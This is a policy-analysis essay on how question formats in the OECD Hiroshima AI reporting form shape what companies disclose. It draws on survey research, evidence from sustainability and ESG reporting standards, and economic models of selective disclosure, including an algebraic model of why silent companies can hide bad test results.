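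Fixed choices can also make a badly worded question worse. Question 15 covers both whether a company publishes reports on its AI systems and whether non-specialists can understand them, but the only answers are "yes", "no" and "not applicable". A company that publishes highly technical reports has no accurate answer. In free text, it could write that it publishes reports but they are hard to read.

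### What a blank box means

A blank box can be harder to interpret than a tick. None of the 13 lists has an option for "no" or "none", and only seven include "not applicable". A company that leaves a box blank may not follow the practice, may think it irrelevant, or may not have asked the department that would know.

In questions 8 and 11, on secure testing and cybersecurity, companies can also skip the boxes and describe their approach under "other". This makes the form easier for companies that don't fit the list, but anyone who counts only the ticks will underestimate how many companies follow each practice.

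Survey research suggests that some people who leave a tick-box blank would say yes if asked directly. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (2006), Jolene Smyth, Don Dillman and two colleagues asked some people to tick every item that applied on a list, and others to answer yes or no to each item on the same list. The yes-or-no group chose more items in all 16 comparisons, which came from two web surveys and one paper survey. They also took longer, which suggests that they thought harder about each item.

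The people in those surveys were students, who had less reason than a company to look good. A company that has to answer yes or no for each practice might stretch the truth to avoid a column of noes. But a false "yes" would be a specific claim that a journalist or former employee could challenge, while a blank doesn't commit the company to anything.

Other templates already use separate questions. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment for organisations that develop or use AI, begins with a yes-or-no question about whether they keep a record of their AI systems. An organisation that answers no skips the rest of that section. Requiring a yes or no for all 17 practices in question 2 of the Hiroshima form would be tedious, though, and might discourage the small companies the OECD wants to attract. A shorter list would probably be better than a long one with ambiguous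 blanks.

The OECD has already found good solutions in a few places. Question 14.A, on controls for AI agents (systems that can plan and act with some independence), includes the option "Not currently implemented". In question 11, a company can state that its contracts leave responsibility for cybersecurity to its suppliers. Readers can then distinguish a company that relies on someone else's security from one that has neglected the subject. Similar options would make most of the other lists clearer.

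### What nobody put on the list

Whoever writes a list of fixed options has to know in advance what matters. This is difficult in AI because the technology can change considerably between two editions of a form. The 2025 form doesn't mention AI agents. Yet 26 of the first 31 organisations to file under version 2.0 build or deploy them, according to *Governing agentic AI*, a December 2026 OECD blog post by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi. A list written in early 2025 would probably have had no box for the risks these systems pose, whereas companies could have described them in free text.

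Most of the lists in version 2.0 have an "other" box, but such boxes may not capture much. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. When people answered in their own words, only about 2% named any of four particular problems, one of which was the quality of public schools. When Schuman and Scott showed other people a list of those four problems and invited them to name a different one if they preferred, 60% chose a problem from the list.

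The effect on companies may be smaller than in Schuman and Scott's experiment, which studied opinions. Opinions are easier to sway than a company's knowledge of its own testing, and the respondents had to choose one problem, while a company can tick several boxes. But the experiment suggests that people take a list as a guide to what kind of answer its author wants, so inviting them to add something else doesn't make the list equivalent to an open question.

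The reports on AI agents show what free text can add. Russo and Choi found that 20 of the 26 organisations with agents reported specific practices for identifying the risks, a description that closely matches one of the boxes in question 2. Sixteen described how they dealt with agents in their wider risk management. Only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to. There is no separate box for that kind of assessment, so readers who looked only at the ticks would have missed it.

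The other 18 organisations may also assess these things. The OECD didn't directly ask whether they did, and some may have left it out to save space. If the OECD adds a box for such assessments, readers will be able to count them properly, but some companies may tick it after only a brief check of an agent's tools.

Adding boxes also makes reports harder to compare over time. If the list changes every year, readers can't easily tell whether a company improved or just had more boxes to tick. But the fields have to change to keep up with new risks. One solution is to keep a fixed core of questions from year to year and cover new subjects in free text until it's clear which facts are worth a field.

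Structured fields work best for facts that a designer can name in advance and that companies can report in the same way. They let readers compare answers, and they expose gaps as long as "no" is an option. But they don't capture risks the designer didn't foresee, and a company ticks the same box whether it follows a practice minimally or thoroughly. Free text lets a company describe an unusual risk or give a detailed account of a test, but the company can also choose to leave these out.

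### Where version 2.0 still requires sentences

The OECD kept free text for two of the most important subjects and made both answers compulsory. Question 1.A is about the threshold at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" unless the company reduces it. In a note that the 2025 form lacked, the OECD describes setting this threshold by what a system can do, such as giving useful help to someone building a weapon, or by how serious, widespread and reversible the harm would be.

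Risk thresholds suit free text because companies set them in different ways, and a list of options would hide their reasoning. But a company without formal thresholds may describe its general policies instead. Examples of situations in which a company's own systems could pose an unreasonable risk are optional, so it can complete the question without naming any danger from its own products.

Question 2.A is about how a company decides to release a model or system. The OECD lists what to describe: who has the authority to decide, what evidence they need, what limits they should bear in mind when reading test results, who must approve the release, and which safeguards must be in place. This list is specific enough for readers to check an answer against it, which is a clear improvement on the general questions of 2025. If a company writes only that it has "a rigorous review process", readers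 can see that it hasn't said who can stop a release.

The question covers the company's normal process, though, not any particular decision. Northgate could name its release committee and describe the evidence it reviews without mentioning the email feature that it held back. Its answers about agents might not reveal the decision either. If the chatbot can't use any other tools, Northgate could truthfully answer "no" when asked whether it develops or deploys agents, and would then skip the list of controls. The OECD could fix this by adding one sentence to 2.A: *Describe the most recent release that this process delayed, changed or stopped.*

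Question 4 would also be clearer if it combined formats. It could begin with a choice: *Do you pay people outside your company who report faults in your AI systems? Yes, no, or not relevant to our role.* Companies that answer yes would then tick whether the programme covers security flaws, harmful output or both, and enter how many reports they received and paid for in the past 12 months. A final free-text box could ask for one fault the programme uncovered and what the company did about it. A company with weak products might receive more reports, so the numbers alone wouldn't show which programme was better. The example would help readers interpret them.

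### Adding labels without replacing the text

Designers can also make free text easier to compare by adding machine-readable labels to it. In 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began requiring companies to tag their financial statements in a format called XBRL. Each tag identifies what a figure represents, such as revenue or a tax expense, so investors can use software to extract the same item from thousands of reports without reading each one.

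The SEC introduced the rule in stages, starting with the largest companies. At first, companies could tag each note to their accounts as a single block, but later they had to tag the individual figures inside the notes. Elizabeth Blankespoor used this timetable in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2019) to compare companies that had just started tagging the figures in their notes with similar companies that didn't yet have to. The companies that had started tagging increased the number of figures they disclosed in their notes.

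The SEC had made the information easier to process without changing what companies had to disclose. Blankespoor concluded that companies consider how much effort it takes investors, regulators and others to use a report. If that also applies to AI companies, the OECD might get more specific answers by making them easier to search and compare.

The effect would probably be weaker for Hiroshima reports. American companies already had to publish audited accounts, and their investors had money at stake. These companies had plenty of figures to disclose, whereas much of a Hiroshima report describes policies and procedures. Tags also don't guarantee comparability, because companies can create their own XBRL tags when no standard one fits, which causes the same problem as an "other" box on a list.

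Most questions in Version 2.0 have a field where a company can list the tools or metrics it uses, either by choosing them from an OECD catalogue or by proposing additions to it. If two companies name the same safety test, a reader can find both answers without interpreting two different descriptions. But the field records only which test they used. The OECD could add fields for the version of the test, the model and the result, and still let companies write the explanation in their own words.

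### Did the new form change the answers?

No one has yet measured the effect of the redesign. Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues, who work on the framework at the OECD, wrote that version 2.0 makes reported practices easier to compare, because readers can see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The form's layout does make comparison easier, but that doesn't establish that companies now reveal more about their risks than they did in 2025. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of reports filed by 15 January 2027.

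More organisations are taking part, which was one of the aims. The OECD's public list shows 35 reports from October and November 2026, compared with 25 from the whole of 2025. However, recruitment by French officials and industry groups, rather than the simpler form, could explain all of the increase. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Ten of the 35 reports came from French organisations, while none of the 2025 reports did.

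At least 15 organisations appear on the list in both years, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Researchers could run a better test by taking one subject, such as outside testing, and counting the named testers, dates, quantities and unresolved faults in each organisation's 2025 and 2026 answers. If the new form works as intended, the free-text follow-ups should contain more of these facts than the old answers did. If companies treat a tick as a complete answer, the follow-ups should be shorter than the old answers and no more specific.

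Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of the form, because the law also changed between the two rounds. New EU rules took effect and California passed SB 53, so a large developer may have had more information ready to publish in 2026 regardless of what the OECD asked. The OECD could separate these effects by giving a random half of companies a yes-or-no question about each practice and the other half the current tick lists. With only a few dozen reports a year, the experiment would detect only large differences, but it would provide the first direct evidence of how question format changes what AI companies disclose.

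## Did reporting standards make sustainability reports more specific and comparable?

Sustainability reporting went through a change like the OECD's redesign, but more slowly and on a far larger scale. Over about 20 years, thousands of companies that had reported however they liked adopted common standards, many by choice, so researchers can compare their reports from before and after. The standards seem to have led companies to cover more of the same topics. They did much less to make the writing specific, and readers still often can't compare two companies' figures.

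### The position in 2016

SASB provided an early baseline while its standards were still provisional. Its staff checked the annual SEC filings of leading companies in 79 industries for the topics that SASB considered important to each industry. SASB published the results in December 2016, according to IAS Plus' *Recent sustainability and integrated reporting developments* (2016). The companies addressed 81% of the topics. But 53% of those disclosures were boilerplate and less than 24% included a metric, according to Accounting Today's *Companies struggle to go beyond boilerplate in sustainability disclosures*. Overall, the companies therefore provided a metric for less than one in five of the topics.

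Companies were vaguest about what SASB called social capital, which includes data security, privacy and product safety. They addressed these topics more often than any others (87%), but with the most boilerplate (59%) and the fewest metrics (17%). They did better on workforce matters such as injuries and pay, where 37% of disclosures included a metric. Robert Herz, a board member of the SASB Foundation, told Accounting Today that the better reporting on workforce matters didn't surprise him, because past problems with factory conditions overseas had drawn attention to the subject.

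SASB had a stake in these results because it was promoting its standards as the remedy. But academic researchers later found similar vagueness, even after many companies had adopted the standards.

### What 15,000 documents contain

Kim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Sustainability Disclosures Disclose?*, collected more than 15,000 sustainability documents that over 2,100 American companies published between 1998 and 2023. There is no objective measure of a good report, so the researchers turned common complaints about these reports into features that a language model could check for in each sentence.

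The researchers measured specificity, quantitative content, negative news and promotional language, which they called "fluff". They modelled fluff on the legal idea of puffery, a boast too vague for anyone to rely on. Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds* defines the fluff ratio as the number of vague or meaningless sentences divided by the total number of sentences, and gives "Our aim is to be a leader in the industry" as an example of fluff. An invented example of a specific, quantitative and negative sentence is "Injuries at our Ohio plant rose by 12% in 2022". The language model also counted tables and figures and recorded which frameworks each report followed. It could identify specific sentences but could not tell whether they were true.

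The number of companies publishing sustainability reports and adopting reporting frameworks surged after 2015, but the average report became less specific, less quantitative and fluffier. This was partly because first-time reporters tended to write thinner reports, but specificity and quantitative content also fell among companies that had been reporting for years. About 27% of the text was fluff, 13% of sentences were quantitative and only 7% were negative, according to Altiorem's research summary, *What do sustainability disclosures disclose?*

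To find out whether frameworks helped, the researchers compared companies that adopted one with companies that hadn't yet done so, and looked at how each group's reports changed. Hajin Kim, the lead author, describes the clearest results in *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*:

- GRI adopters used more tables, but a smaller share of their sentences contained numbers.
- SASB adopters wrote less fluff, but a smaller share of their sentences contained numbers too.
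- TCFD adopters wrote less fluff and disclosed more negative news.

None of the three frameworks brought a clear gain in specificity, and the changes in the text were small. Altiorem, whose account differs from Kim's in some details, reports that fluff fell by 4% to 7% and quantitative sentences by 4% to 14%. In an average report, the largest of these changes would reduce fluff from 27% of the text to about 25%, and quantitative sentences from 13% to about 11%. Tables, however, increased by 13% for SASB and 79% for GRI.

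That growth suggests a more favourable reading of the fall in quantitative sentences. Frameworks may have led companies to move some numbers into tables instead of removing them. If a company moves 50 emissions figures from its paragraphs into a table, the figures become easier to find, but the researchers would record a decline in quantitative sentences because they counted tables separately.

Companies' reports improved little with experience. Companies that had reported for longer wrote more concrete reports, but mainly because early starters differed from late starters. When the researchers followed individual companies and allowed for general trends, most of the improvement disappeared. The remaining improvement came in the first few years of reporting, when companies cut some fluff, added tables and became slightly more specific. The OECD therefore can't assume that AI companies will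 write better Hiroshima reports just because they file one every year.

### Evidence from 30 countries

In *Environmental and Social Disclosure Has Evolved Around the World* (2023), a larger study that used older software, Yan Lin, Rui Shen, Jasmine Wang and Julia Yu analysed over 210,000 annual reports published by listed companies in 30 countries between 2001 and 2020. They built a dictionary of environmental and social terms to find the relevant sentences. They then counted the sentences that contained stock phrases, and measured specificity by how often the text referred to particular people, places, organisations, times or numbers.

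Lin and her co-authors wrote in an article for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, that the share of boilerplate in sustainability reports rose from 3.6% to over 12.5%, while specificity fell slightly. Companies wrote more about sustainability and used less boilerplate after adopting a voluntary framework, but they used more boilerplate after governments made disclosure compulsory. Their text also became less specific after each country's most comprehensive mandate, though not after its first.

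Lin and colleagues suggest that companies forced to disclose may do so grudgingly and reuse old text. *Disentangling the concept of comparability in sustainability reporting* (Korca, Costa and Bouten, 2023) cites similar evidence from the European Union, where a 2014 directive required large companies to report on sustainability. Companies that had not reported before often used boilerplate to hide poor performance, protect commercial information or save effort. The directive didn't prescribe a reporting standard, so it required reports without providing a template. The poor results after mandates are therefore weaker evidence against a law that specifies exactly what companies must disclose.

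Both studies measured proportions, which can miss an increase in the total amount of information. In the 30 countries, the median company wrote over 1,700 words on environmental and social matters in 2020, more than six times as many as in 2001. If specificity fell only slightly while the text grew that much, companies must have disclosed far more facts in total.

Boilerplate can't explain most of the growth either, although Lin and her co-authors wrote for ECGI that it did. Suppose a company wrote 280 words in 2001, of which 3.6% were boilerplate, and 1,700 words in 2020, of which 12.5% were. Boilerplate would have grown from about 10 words to about 210, which accounts for 14% of the added text. The true share may be higher, because a search for stock phrases misses vague sentences that use other words.

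Commenting on the American reports, Maximilian Müller, an accounting researcher at the University of Cologne, told Trellis that companies that disclose more figures also need more text to explain their methods and assumptions. He was concerned that readers might struggle to find the hard information in all that text, not that it had disappeared.

### Why the studies differ on frameworks

| | Kim and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
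|---|---|---|
| Documents | Over 15,000 sustainability documents | Over 210,000 annual reports |
| Companies | Over 2,100 in the United States | 24,271 in 30 countries |
| Years | 1998–2023 | 2001–2020 |
| Vague language over time | Rose | Rose |
| Specificity over time | Fell | Fell slightly |
| After companies adopted a voluntary framework | Less fluff with SASB and TCFD, fewer quantitative sentences with GRI and SASB, no clear gain in specificity | Less boilerplate, with a gain in specificity reported in one of two summaries |

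Both studies found that companies used less vague language after adopting some frameworks. They differ mainly on whether companies also gave more specific facts. The two summaries by Lin and her co-authors are also inconsistent on this. The ECGI article lists greater specificity among the benefits of voluntary frameworks, while the earlier summary mentions less generic language, more infographics and more similar text from year to year, but not greater specificity.

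Some of the difference comes from the type of document. An annual report is mainly for investors, and a company that adopts a framework might add a few precise paragraphs to a short section on the environment. A sustainability report can run to many pages, so the same facts would make up a smaller share of it. The studies also used different measures. Lin and colleagues searched for stock phrases, while Kim and colleagues had a language model judge whether each sentence was promotional, which could catch a boast in any wording.

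Companies also choose whether to adopt a framework. Bochkay, Choi and Hales (2022), in *When companies choose their reporting standards*, found that a company's size, peers, investors and existing sustainability reporting helped explain whether it used the SASB standards. A company might hire a sustainability team, which then adopts SASB and writes better reports. Comparing that company with others that hadn't yet adopted SASB wouldn't separate the effect of the standard from that of the new team. Neither study can rule this out, as both groups of researchers acknowledge.

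Companies that adopt a framework may also differ in how fully they follow it. GRI distinguishes reports written "in accordance with" its standards from those written only "with reference to" them, and Kim wants other organisations to require similarly clear wording. If many adopters follow only part of a framework, researchers will underestimate what full use would achieve.

### What it takes to compare two figures

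A figure can be specific without being comparable. Under the ISSB's first standard, companies' reports are comparable if they make similar things look similar and different things look different. For two emissions figures, that requires the same metric, unit, period and boundary (the sites and activities covered).

For example, suppose two invented cement companies, Alder and Birch, report their carbon dioxide emissions. Alder reports 720,000 metric tonnes and Birch reports 1,000,000 American short tons, each about 9% lighter than a metric tonne. Alder's figure covers only nine months because the company changed its accounting year. The figure also counts only emissions from Alder's own sites, while Birch's includes those from the electricity it buys. In a full year, Alder makes 1.7 million tonnes of cement and Birch makes 1.3 million.

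| Adjustment | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 720,000 tonnes | 1,000,000 short tons |
| Same unit | 720,000 tonnes | 907,000 tonnes |
| Same period, assuming steady production | 960,000 tonnes | 907,000 tonnes |
| Same boundary, adding 60,000 tonnes for Alder's electricity | 1,020,000 tonnes | 907,000 tonnes |
| Emissions per tonne of cement | 0.60 tonnes | 0.70 tonnes |

The published figures make Alder look cleaner. After three corrections, its total emissions are higher than Birch's, but its emissions per tonne of cement are still lower. A government adding up national emissions needs the total, while a builder choosing a supplier needs the figure per tonne. A template that required only "carbon emissions" would have allowed both companies' original answers.

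Even matching figures can mislead if the harm behind them differs. In IÉSEG's *Apples and oranges?*, Lies Bouten, a researcher who worked with Korca, gives the example of two companies that use the same amount of water, one of them in a region where water is scarce. A designer who wants to capture that difference has to ask about location as well as volume.

Standards also differ in who chooses the topics. SASB lists topics for each industry, while GRI expects a company to choose them after consulting the people it affects. A fixed list makes comparison easier, but Korca and colleagues warn that it can leave out topics that matter to people with little influence, such as a local community.

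### Whether standards deliver comparability

Cheng, Lou and Yang (2023), in *ESG Reporting Divergence*, tested the simplest part of comparability, which is whether companies report on the same things. They used data on 122 items, such as water consumption and the number of customer complaints, for American companies from 2006 to 2020. For each pair of companies in an industry, they calculated:

similarity = items both companies reported ÷ items at least one of them reported

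If one company reports 50 items and another reports 40, with 30 in common, they report 60 different items in total, so their similarity is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. The operations of the energy companies EQT and Hess, for instance, can both produce carbon monoxide, but in 2020 only EQT reported its emissions of the gas.

Pairs of companies that followed the same framework reported more of the same items than other pairs did. Companies that choose the same framework may already be alike, so this doesn't prove that the framework made the difference. The EU's reporting rules provide better evidence. After the EU introduced them, reports became more alike in American industries where many companies had European subsidiaries, relative to other American industries. This relative increase in similarity came from environmental reporting.

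Rouen, Sachdeva and Yoon found a similar effect on the choice of topics. They collected large American companies' sustainability reports from 2010 to 2021 and used SASB's lists to identify which topics mattered financially in each sector. After SASB released its standards, the relative amount of information on those topics rose by 11%. Companies that had helped write the standards made this change earlier. Serafeim (2025) found that companies also talked more about SASB's topics in earnings calls with investors. The increase was largest among companies that had previously said little about them.

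So standards can influence which subjects companies cover. But Cheng and colleagues recorded only whether a company reported an item, not how the company measured it. Alder and Birch would get the same score because both reported carbon emissions. Two companies with the same empty paragraph about climate policy would also get the same score.

Korca and colleagues read three years of reports from two Italian banks that both used GRI and found them hard to compare. The banks omitted some methods and baselines, and didn't always use the scales GRI requested. Two banks are only an illustration, but sharing a country and a standard should have made their reports unusually easy to compare.

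Similar reports can also be a bad sign. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) analyzed climate disclosures by 828 American companies, found widespread similarity in style, and attributed it to imitation. When different companies' reports sound the same, they don't meet the second half of the ISSB's definition of comparability, that different things should look different.

### Why ratings of the same company disagree

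Rating agencies that read these reports often reach different conclusions about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect correlation. For credit ratings, which estimate the risk that a borrower won't repay, the correlation is 0.99.

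The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. For example, one agency may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency may include lobbying while another ignores it.
- Weight, meaning how much each category counts towards the final rating, accounted for only 6%.

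Agencies can measure the same topic very differently. For water, the six agencies used 11 indicators, including total use, recycling and management programmes, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.36.

Better disclosure could solve only part of this problem. The agencies' assessments had a correlation of only 0.59 even on whether a company's chief executive also chaired its board, which anyone can look up. Agencies also tended to give a company they liked high scores in every category. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, attribute 30% of the differences in scores between industries to agencies' choices about which companies to compare with one another. Disagreement between ratings therefore partly reflects how agencies work, so it isn't a reliable test of companies' reports.

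Research is mixed on whether disclosure reduces disagreement among ESG rating agencies. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. A longer report may give each agency more to interpret in its own way. By contrast, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (2022) reports greater agreement about companies that used GRI at an advanced level. Both findings could hold if the format of a disclosure matters more than its length.

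Cheng and colleagues found that rating agencies disagreed more about a company whose reported items differed from those of its peers. The link was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in that difference went with a rise in disagreement of less than 0.05 standard deviations. The practical effect may be greater, because investment funds relied about a third less on ratings when deciding how much of such a company to own.

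### Why publishing changed more than content

Kim explains this pattern using the legal distinction between a clear-cut rule, such as a speed limit, and a general requirement, such as driving with reasonable care. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report or adopted a named framework, so a company that hasn't will look bad. It's much harder to agree on whether a report is specific or frank enough, so outsiders have weaker grounds for objecting. Voluntary pressure therefore quickly led companies to publish reports and adopt frameworks, but hardly changed how specific or frank the reports were.

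Publication figures fit this explanation. Among the large American companies that Rouen and colleagues studied, the share with a sustainability report rose from 35% in 2010 to 86% in 2020. GRI is for a broad public and SASB is for investors, yet more than 80% of the reports that followed GRI in 2022 also followed SASB.

Cost could also explain the pattern. Publishing a report is fairly cheap, but measuring emissions at every site is expensive, so companies may have stayed vague because they didn't have the numbers. In that case, reports should have become more quantitative as companies built measurement systems, but Kim and colleagues found little improvement as companies gained experience. That makes cost less likely to be the main explanation, although some companies may never have paid for the systems.

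Kim's explanation needs one qualification, because the contents of reports did change where a standard was clear about what to report. SASB has clear-cut lists of topics, and companies moved towards those topics. Altiorem also identifies the Science Based Targets initiative, which asks companies to set measurable emissions targets, as the only scheme whose participants became both more specific and more quantitative. Those companies had chosen to set targets and may already have been more serious about measurement. Still, both cases suggest that a form changes what companies report when readers can easily see what is missing. That supports questions like the rewritten 1f, in which a company must name its outside testers or write "withheld".

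Kim recommends that organisations agree on what a good disclosure contains for each topic. A voluntary scheme can help by testing questions and metrics that a government later makes compulsory. The Hiroshima framework could do this for AI, but only if the OECD collects facts precise enough to show which metrics work.

### What this means for AI

The evidence on how companies behave probably applies to AI too. If the OECD makes it easier to file a Hiroshima report, more companies will probably do so, but they won't necessarily reveal more about their risks. The first companies to take part may also be more open than later ones, so a fall in the average specificity of reports could come entirely from newcomers. This is another reason to compare the same organisations' answers from year to year.

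SASB's 2016 review found that companies in other industries wrote the most boilerplate and gave the fewest metrics on a group of topics that includes data security, privacy and product safety. These three topics are close to the subjects of AI risk reports. AI companies' vagueness about them may have less to do with AI than with how hard they are to measure and the legal risk of admitting faults.

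The evidence on metrics transfers less well. Alder's and Birch's figures were hard to compare, but each problem had a solution because carbon dioxide has an agreed unit. Most AI risks don't. Suppose a competitor of Northgate, the invented chatbot company, reports that its outside testers found 30 faults, while Northgate's found 14. Each of the four conditions for comparing emissions now causes trouble:

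- **Unit:** One company may count every wording that gets past a safeguard as a separate fault, while the other counts them all as one.
- **Boundary:** One company may have tested the model alone, and the other the finished product with its filters and tools.
- **Metric:** A count of faults doesn't show how easily an attacker could find them or how much harm they could do.
- **Period:** Either company may have changed its model since the test.

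Adjusting for effort doesn't make the fault counts comparable. Northgate's five specialists worked for ten days each, or 50 days in total. If the competitor paid for 300 days, its testers found 0.1 faults a day, compared with 0.28 for Northgate's. But testers usually find the easiest faults first, so a longer test will tend to have a lower daily rate even if the products are equally weak. And while higher emissions are always worse, a higher fault count may mean that a company looked harder.

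Failure rates need context, as water figures do. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations will give it about ten times a day if it has a million conversations daily, and about 1,000 times a day if it has 100 million. The two cases would look the same on a template that included only the failure rate.

Some facts about AI have agreed units, such as the energy used in training, the number of computing operations, the date of a test and the hours that testers worked. Designers can standardise these now, using the lessons of ESG reporting about units and boundaries. For measures of danger, it would be safer to require companies to report their method alongside each result. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because this would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. The same objection applies to choosing a single AI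 safety score before anyone knows whether it predicts harm.

There may never be a good way to check such a score. In a later article, also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. A credit agency can see which borrowers failed to repay. The worst AI risks are events that have not happened, and a developer whose model has caused no disaster may have been careful or lucky.

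AI companies replace their models often, which also makes comparisons over time harder. A yearly form can record a company's general procedures, but test results need a separate entry for each release.

Comparing one company's models with each other may be more realistic than comparing companies. Northgate could run the same test on its old and new chatbots, with the same testers, number of days and definition of a fault, and publish both results. Customers could then see whether the new version did better on that test, provided that Northgate hadn't trained it to pass. They still couldn't tell whether Northgate's chatbot was safer than its competitor's.

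## Why do companies leave out bad news, and can a form prevent it?

Selective disclosure means reporting favourable facts while leaving out known unfavourable ones. Companies have an obvious motive, which is to look good. But in 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, each argued that selective disclosure shouldn't fool anyone. If readers assume that a silent company is hiding bad results, almost every company does better by publishing its results, even mediocre ones. The argument's premises often fail in practice, but a well-designed form can make some of them hold.

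### How silence should give a company away

Suppose five companies run the same safety test on their chatbots, which score 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, where a higher score is safer. Customers know the five scores but not which company got which. If nobody publishes, customers assume each chatbot has the average score, 6, so the companies with 10 and 8 gain by publishing. The three remaining scores average 4, so the company with 6 publishes too. The last two scores, 4 and 2, average 3, so the company with 4 also publishes. Customers can then work out that the last company scored 2, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

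Economists call this unravelling. Kim uses it to explain why nearly all large companies now publish a sustainability report, although the reports still contain little bad news.

Unravelling requires companies to tell the truth when they publish. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, an economics article, attributes this honesty to laws against fraud, which stop a company with a poor product from copying the claims of one with a good product. Unravelling also requires statements specific enough to be false, because a company with something to hide can use boilerplate without lying. A company that scored 2 can't truthfully say that it scored 8, but it can leave out the score and truthfully say that it tests its products rigorously.

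For every company to publish, publishing must also cost nothing. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that even a modest cost keeps the companies with the worst results silent. Suppose any result from 0 (worst) to 1 is equally likely, and publishing costs a company as much as a 0.1-point drop in readers' estimate of its result. If every company below 0.2 stays silent, readers assume a silent company has the group's average result, 0.1. A company with exactly 0.2 would also end up with 0.1 after the cost of publishing, so it gains nothing by publishing, and companies with lower results would lose by it. The bottom fifth therefore stays silent, even though readers understand that the silent companies are the ones with the worst results.

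Agarwal and Suarez (2024) applied this reasoning to carbon emissions. In their model, only the cleanest companies pay to disclose, and investors charge all the others the same higher price for funding. Encouraging more disclosure has mixed effects, because companies that start disclosing may get cheaper funding, expand and emit more. A form with simple fields can make an answer cheaper to prepare, but it can't do much about the harm a company suffers from telling competitors something useful.

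Readers must also notice silence and distrust it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment where one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they correctly predicted how the uninformed players would react. Many of the uninformed players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of company reports seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a company left out.

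An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose something. A labelled box left empty does this fairly well, but few readers would notice that Microsoft's four paragraphs on outside testing named no testers.

Finally, readers have to agree on what counts as good news. *Silence is Safest* (2018) is about companies that may find it safer to say nothing because they don't know what their audience prefers. AI companies face this problem with the number of faults they find, since readers could take a high count as a sign of either a thorough test or a bad product.

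### Hiding among companies that never ran the test

In the example with five chatbots, customers knew that every company had a score. Usually they don't know this, so when a company publishes no result, they can't tell whether the result was bad or the company never ran the test. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the analysis in 1988. This is probably the most relevant failure for AI, since there is no standard set of tests that every developer runs.

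A simple model shows how much a company can hide. Suppose the probability that a company has run a test is *q*, and any result from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Readers know these odds but can't tell whether a silent company ran the test. A company that ran it publishes the result if publishing makes the company look better than silence would.

If there are 1,000 companies and *q* is 0.9, 900 have a result and 100 don't. If readers first assume that silent companies average 0.5, the 450 tested companies below that level stay silent. Their results average 0.25 and the 100 untested companies would average 0.5, so the silent group as a whole averages about 0.30. Readers lower their estimate to match, and tested companies between 0.30 and 0.5 start to publish. The estimate keeps falling until it settles at about 0.24. The untested companies keep it from falling further, so tested companies with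 results below it still benefit from staying silent.

The stopping point, *x*, is where a company's own result equals the average that readers assign to silent companies. A share 1 − *q* of all companies are untested and average ½. A share *qx* are tested but silent, and average *x*/2. So:

x = [(1 − q) × ½ + qx × x/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qx]

Multiplying both sides by twice the bottom line and collecting the terms gives:

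qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is:

x = [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] ÷ q

Now write *s* for the square root of 1 − *q*. Then 1 − *q* is *s*², and *q* is 1 − *s*², or (1 − *s*)(1 + *s*). The solution becomes *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ [(1 − *s*)(1 + *s*)], which simplifies to:

x = s ÷ (1 + s)

Because results are spread evenly, *x* is also the share of tested companies that stay silent. By the same algebra, *s* is the share of all companies that stay silent, and a fraction 1 − *s* of those are hiding a result.

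| Companies that ran the test | Tested companies that stay silent | All companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9% | 10% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, fewer companies can hide bad results and readers judge silence more harshly. But withholding declines slowly, and even when 99% of companies have run the test, 9% of those with a result don't disclose it. These companies have the worst results, so their silence matters a great deal to anyone worried mainly about the most dangerous products.

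Real readers are probably less astute than those in the model, who know how common testing is and can adjust for it. If real readers assume that silent companies have average results, as the less suspicious players in the experiment might, half of the tested companies can hide their results, whatever the value of *q*.

### Asking whether the company ran the test

A form can separate the two kinds of silence by including one compulsory yes-or-no question, "Did you run this test?" Untested companies answer "no". Companies that answer "yes" and leave the result blank can no longer pass for untested ones, so unravelling starts again among them. For this group, *q* in the formula becomes 1, and both *s* and the share that can hide become 0. The form doesn't need to require the result, provided that readers notice when it is missing and publishing the result is little burden to the company.

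The tick lists in the 2026 Hiroshima form have no such field, so a company that ran a test and disliked the result can leave the box blank, as a company that never ran the test would.

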